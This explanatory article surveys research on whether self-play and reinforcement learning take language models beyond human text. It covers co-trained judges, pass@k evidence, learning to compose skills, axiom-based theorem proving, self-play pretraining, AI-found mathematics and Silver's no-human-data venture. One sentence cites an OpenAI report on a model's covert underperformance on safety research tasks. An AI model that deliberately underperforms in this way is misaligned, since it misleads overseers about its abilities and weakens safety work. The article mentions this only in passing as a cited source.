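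After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Six of the measures have checkable answers or instructions. The seventh, AlpacaEval, measures how often a judge, in this case another Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama's score rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, but Qwen's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. The evidence for improvement on open-ended tasks is therefore limited to Llama's score from this judge.

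### J-Zero: training the judge as well

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned judge but trains it along with the proposer and the solver. The solver's reward is the judge's score, and the proposer's reward is higher for tasks on which the solver scores poorly. To avoid reinforcing the judge's own opinions, the researchers train it on pairs of answers, assuming in advance which answer in each pair is better.

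In half the pairs, the solver's answer should beat the proposer's, because only the solver has practiced answering. In the other half, an answer the models assemble from smaller subtasks should beat one the solver writes in a single step. This is the idea behind Christiano's amplification. For a travel plan, the subtasks might be choosing flights, hotels and activities for each day.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to check these assumptions. In the first iteration, it preferred the solver's answer in 88% of the first kind of pair, but it preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of the second kind. With equal numbers of each kind, barely more than half of the judge's training labels were right. Later, it preferred the solver's answer in about 66% of the first kind and the assembled answer in 70% to 80% of the second, so the labels became more reliable overall as the solver improved.

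| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero improved through all ten iterations, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. A version of J-Zero with a fixed judge improved at a similar rate for three iterations and then leveled off, which is strong evidence that the judge has to improve with the solver. Still, that version achieved about 80% of the total gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model whose developers used people and AI to curate its preference data. J-Zero's "zero data" label therefore doesn't count a substantial amount of human judgment.

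Language models also gave all the open-ended scores. A Qwen model judged AlpacaEval and one part of a second benchmark, and Google's Gemma judged creative writing. Neither was the judge used in training, so the solver can't simply have learned the training judge's quirks, but different models may give high scores to the same kinds of answer. About two-thirds of the open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6.2 to 28.6.

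Shared taste can't explain all of the gains, because the model also improved on tasks with checkable answers. The training judge became less biased by style, and on a separate test, its accuracy at recognizing good answers that were written more plainly than bad ones rose from 85% to 90%.

Part of the gain may instead come from learning to answer like an assistant. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been trained as a chatbot, and even practicing mathematics with R-Zero nearly doubled its AlpacaEval score. When Chu and colleagues applied J-Zero to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as a chatbot, the open-ended average rose only from 17.0 to 17.3.

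## Does self-play take language models beyond human text?

Some of J-Zero's gain may have come from bringing out abilities the model already had. The same doubt applies to most reinforcement learning on language models, which may add new abilities or only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. If it only adds reliability, self-play is unlikely to take a model far beyond the human text it started from.

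### What pass@k measures

Researchers usually try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 2%. Afterward, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

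| Attempts per problem | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves almost three times as many problems as the original. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model solves nearly all of them, while the trained model solves only half.

In a real test, nobody knows *p*. Researchers sample *n* answers to a problem, count the number *c* that are right, and estimate

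pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the share of such choices that contain no right answer. If two of 64 answers are right, the estimate for eight attempts is 24%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%,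 while pass@256 fell.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach some right answers by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one solution that was correct throughout for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and luck is a poor explanation for them because a program has to pass every test.

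Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They found that a base model gave high probability to its trained version's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k for both few and many attempts, so the base model's limits did not come from its size or design.

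### Finishing, reliability and reach

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examines what changes when a model's score rises, by comparing 20 publicly released models with the models they started from. All the starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning before answering. An answer that exceeds the length limit counts as wrong, so a model can raise its score just by finishing more answers in time. For example, a model that finishes half its answers and gets 60% of those right scores 30%. If training raises the share it finishes to 80% and changes nothing else, the score rises to 48%.

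Yang divided each gain into finishing (completing more answers), reliability (being right more often among finished answers) and reach. Reach is the points gained on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the points lost on problems where the trained model did the same.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the gain came from finishing more answers within the limit. On some of the problems behind this gain, the starting models scored 44% at the shorter limit and the trained models scored 68%. When Yang gave the starting models 64,000 tokens, they scored 80%. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems they could already solve some of the time. Solving problems that the starting models could not added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics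 and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, the result held for only 3.5% when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

This is strong evidence that new abilities contributed little to these models' scores. But the starting models had already learned from stronger models' reasoning, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

The gains from reinforcement learning can also depend on a small share of a model's tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised its score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write each answer but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making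 the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain.

So the base model could write nearly all of a good solution but went wrong at a few points. The right tokens at those points were not simply the ones it rated most probable, because when the researchers inserted those instead, most of the benefit beyond the opening word disappeared. A method that favors answers to which the base model already assigns high probability didn't help on these problems either.

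### Building new skills from old ones

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had not trained long enough. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites the 2025 paper *ProRL* as arguing that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that its base model fails even after many attempts. Yang's comparison includes a later version of the ProRL model. Under the 8,000-token limit used in its training, all of that model's gain on physics problems came from finishing more answers. This weakens the case for longer training but doesn't settle the matter, because physics was not the model's main subject.

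Another reply is that reinforcement learning can combine skills a model already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model functions that change strings of letters. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles its first letter, then g(f(cat)) is "ttac". After reinforcement learning on combined functions, the model could solve combinations it had never seen, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task whose basic operations the model knew. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

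For a model to learn a new skill, the practice problems have to require it. In a blog post about the experiment, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. They also argue that pass@k comparisons are misleading when the base model already solves most of the test problems, because little room remains for new abilities to show.

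*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect by joining problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Training on pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. However, in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the model had already seen examples with two. Without them, it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the individual problems. A large model's pretraining text probably includes many chains of reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning taught the model to combine steps or strengthened an existing ability.

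Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on data they controlled completely. The data consisted of strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. If one rule shortens "ae" to "c" and another shortens "bc" to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". After pretraining on single steps like these, the model practiced reducing long strings to one letter. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

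Answers could contain at most 256 tokens. A solution that took one step at a time fit within this limit only at the lowest of five difficulty levels. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the first level, three at the second, one at the third and none at the last two. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at the last two levels within 16 attempts.

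It did so by learning valid shortcuts that never appeared in pretraining, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". A comparison model that learned only from its own successful answers improved faster at first but soon stopped. It copied every step of a successful answer, including invalid ones, whereas reinforcement learning also made steps less likely if they were common in failed answers. The shortcuts never became common if the pretraining data rarely showed several shortening steps in a row.

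The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. They taught it to remove one gate at a time, then gave it problems too long to solve that way. At four levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also simplified "X OR (Y XOR Y)" to X, which is valid because "Y XOR Y" is always false. No training example had shown or required this simplification, and the model applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

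This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can build something new. But the problems were hard because of the length limit, so under Yang's method much of the gain would probably count as finishing. Finishing and building something new overlap here, because the model could finish only by learning operations that were not in its pretraining data.

A model may also have more to learn when it uses tools than when it answers from memory. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search a small collection of texts. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding the name of a film's director and then the director's nationality. The table shows how many of 100 questions each version answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

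| Questions | Base model | After imitating expert searches | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

In the last row, the model gained five questions and lost one. Zhai and colleagues call this a substantial expansion, but if training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. The difference from imitation is more convincing. On these questions, reinforcement learning solved nine that imitation missed and missed only one that imitation solved, after both were trained on the same 200 questions.

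The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an emerging view that reinforcement learning makes a base model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce new behavior near the edge of what the model can do. This view fits most of the results above.

### How rare is too rare?

A high pass@k shows that a model can find an answer in a practical number of attempts, but a model with a low pass@k might still find one with more attempts. If 1,024 attempts at a problem all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write almost any solution.

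The same is true of a Go player that moves at random. With 250 choices on each of 75 turns, it will play any particular series of 75 good moves about once in 10¹⁸⁰ games. AlphaZero still learned to play well, even though its untrained network could have played the same moves. Learning can consist entirely of making an almost impossible result likely. The dispute is therefore about how unlikely the solutions were before training. In many of Yue and colleagues' tests, a few hundred attempts were enough to find them.

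Which value of *k* matters also depends on the use. Someone who asks for medical advice can't pick the one good answer from 1,000, so they need a model that answers reliably. A mathematician with a proof checker can automatically discard 999 failed proofs and keep the one that works.

### Habits that come from people

A pretrained model's output probabilities act much like the prior in AlphaZero's search, because they determine which possibilities training explores. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model writes. If a solution needs three unusual steps and the model takes each with a probability of 1%, it will write the whole solution about once in a million attempts. A training run that samples eight answers per problem will almost certainly miss it.

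The random noise that widens AlphaZero's search is less useful in writing, because most random tokens turn a sentence into nonsense.

A language model's prior comes from human text, while AlphaZero's came from self-play. Human text gives the model a head start and teaches it conventions of language that self-play can't recover. But the model also seldom tries approaches that people seldom write about. A system that starts from human data can still go beyond it, as AlphaGo showed with move 37.

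### Mathematics from the axioms

A few researchers have removed the human starting point altogether. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built Minimo, which begins with random weights, the axioms of one area of mathematics, and no human proofs or problems. They point out that the rules of mathematics, unlike those of Go, don't supply a starting position. A mathematician has to choose what to prove, so Minimo learns to propose conjectures as well as prove them.

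Minimo can start from random weights because its network is restricted to symbols that can continue a valid statement. An environment called Peano lists the available proof steps. Monte Carlo tree search, guided by the network's policy and value, searches these steps for a proof. Training steers Minimo toward proposing conjectures that are hard for the current prover but still provable.

At first, Minimo proves only 10–20% of its conjectures, but it also learns from the failures. For example, a search can't prove the conjecture that 2 + 1 = 0, but it may prove that 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. Minimo then treats the search as a successful proof of that statement. One batch of searches can yield hundreds of new true statements. When the researchers removed this step, the proposer ended up writing only easy conjectures.

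They ran five rounds, with 200 conjectures each, in three areas.

| Area | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 5 steps | 11 steps |
| Arithmetic | 4 steps | 7 steps |
| Group theory | 4 steps | 9 steps |

Minimo also got better at proving theorems that people had chosen, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches formal proof. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all natural numbers n and m, which requires induction on the correct variable.

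These are elementary results, and Minimo's harder conjectures were mostly just longer. Its longest proof in group theory was of a mathematically uninteresting statement that multiplies the identity element by itself several times. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a library of proved theorems. Minimo starts every proof from the axioms, so it can't use one theorem to prove the next, and proofs without such intermediate results can become exponentially longer. To build a library, it would also need a way to judge which theorems are worth keeping, and the axioms don't provide one.

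### Predicting text without reading any

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* applies the same idea to pretraining. One network, the proposer, writes programs, and a second network, the learner, predicts their output one byte at a time. The programs run on a universal machine, which can in principle carry out any computation. The machine has eight basic instructions, plus ten abbreviations for common combinations, and every string of instructions runs without an error.

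The researchers tested the learner on text, images, music and other data it hadn't been trained on, and measured how many bits it needed per byte. A learner that assigns equal probability to all 256 possible bytes needs eight. The table compares small, million-parameter learners trained on either the proposer's programs or random ones.

| Test data | Self-play | Random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
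| Program code in C | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Images | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The proposer clearly matters. Within 512 rounds, it found programs that print sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers found none among 164 million random programs. Still, 5.34 bits is a poor score for text, since predicting English prose from character frequencies alone would take roughly 4.5 bits.

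Larger learners with more computing did better, and the researchers compared their rate of improvement with published results for ordinary pretraining. They describe the loss by

L(C) = A · C⁻ᵇ + E,

where *C* is the computing used and *E* is the level that the loss approaches but never passes. A larger *b* means faster progress toward *E*. With *b* = 0.123, ten times the computing removes 25% of the remaining gap, since 10⁻⁰·¹²³ is about 0.75.

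| Data | Gap removed by ten times the computing, self-play | Ordinary pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 25% | 10–20% |
| Images | 28% | 14–21% |
| Code in C | 23% | 32% |
| Formal mathematics | 26% | 32% |

Despite these similar rates, self-play predicts text less well than ordinary pretraining does. The level *E* is higher for self-play because a network that has never seen natural data can't know what a particular word means or who won an election. The paper calls such facts contingent information and says that they have to come from contact with the world. Self-play can teach general structure, such as repetition and nesting. However, a simpler method, training on sentences from randomly generated grammars, gave better predictions of text and code than self-play, though worse ones of images and sound.

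A more direct comparison used self-play as preparation for ordinary pretraining. A model with 24 million parameters that started from a self-taught network instead of random weights needed 35% fewer tokens to finish learning from sound recordings (320 million instead of 496 million) and 28% fewer for images (421 million instead of 588 million). It also learned faster from text, but its lead shrank considerably by the end of training. The figures don't include the computation used for self-play, and nobody has tested the method on models anywhere near the size of a modern chatbot.

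### New mathematics from models that began with text

The strongest evidence that language models can go beyond the human record comes from models that learned from human text. One example concerns the Fourier transform, which separates a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. For a list of *n* numbers, the usual fast method takes about n · log n operations. Andreas Maier recounts in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that on November 24, 2026, OpenAI proved that about n · √(log n) operations are enough in the standard linear-circuit model, and that no method in this model can do better. For a million numbers, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, although constant factors also affect the actual number of operations.

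The proof checker Lean accepted the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on the judgment of a human or a trained model. The result could not have been in the model's training text. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

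These results show that training on human text doesn't limit a model to what people have already discovered, but they don't show which part of the training made the discoveries possible. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports how well the company's pretrained models predict text, and its *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from the same month, describes how GPT-6 Astra changed during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models therefore go through both pretraining and reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can use problems written by people, by the model itself or by both, so this doesn't establish that self-play contributed. DeepMind has published its method for AlphaProof, which practiced mainly on problems from people.

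### Silver's bet against human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, is pursuing the opposite approach. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported in January that Silver had left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company aims to build what Silver calls a superlearner, which would learn everything from its own experience. According to Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement from the investment firm Sequoia, the plan involves no pre-training and no imitation.

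In June, Ineffable Intelligence chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September, investors valued the company at $5 billion and it had added six "cofounders" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning that it rejects large language models as a starting point.

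The best argument for Silver's approach is that human habits may steer a program away from ideas people would never consider. AlphaGo Zero found such ideas without any human games and beat AlphaGo Master, which had started with human games. EQT Ventures' *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* adds an argument from evolution. The first minds had no earlier intelligence to imitate, yet survival and reproduction eventually produced brains that can discover mathematics on about 20 watts.

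Evolution shows that learning without a teacher is possible, but it took billions of years and countless organisms. The 20-watt figure covers only the power a finished brain uses and leaves out the energy needed to produce one. So far, the results supporting Silver's approach come mainly from games, where a program can play millions of times and score every result by the rules. A general superlearner would need an environment rich enough to teach it language and science, and someone would have to build that environment or let the program learn at the speed of the real world.

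Companies that start with human text avoid most of this difficulty. Their models begin with facts and conventions that self-play could not supply, and they solve enough problems from the outset for reinforcement learning to have something to reward. AlphaStar shows how much this can matter, since without human games it lost to the easiest opponent built into StarCraft II. These companies can also cite the new mathematics as evidence for their approach. But they can't show whether a system without human habits would have found the same results, or better ones, because nobody has trained such a system on a comparable scale.
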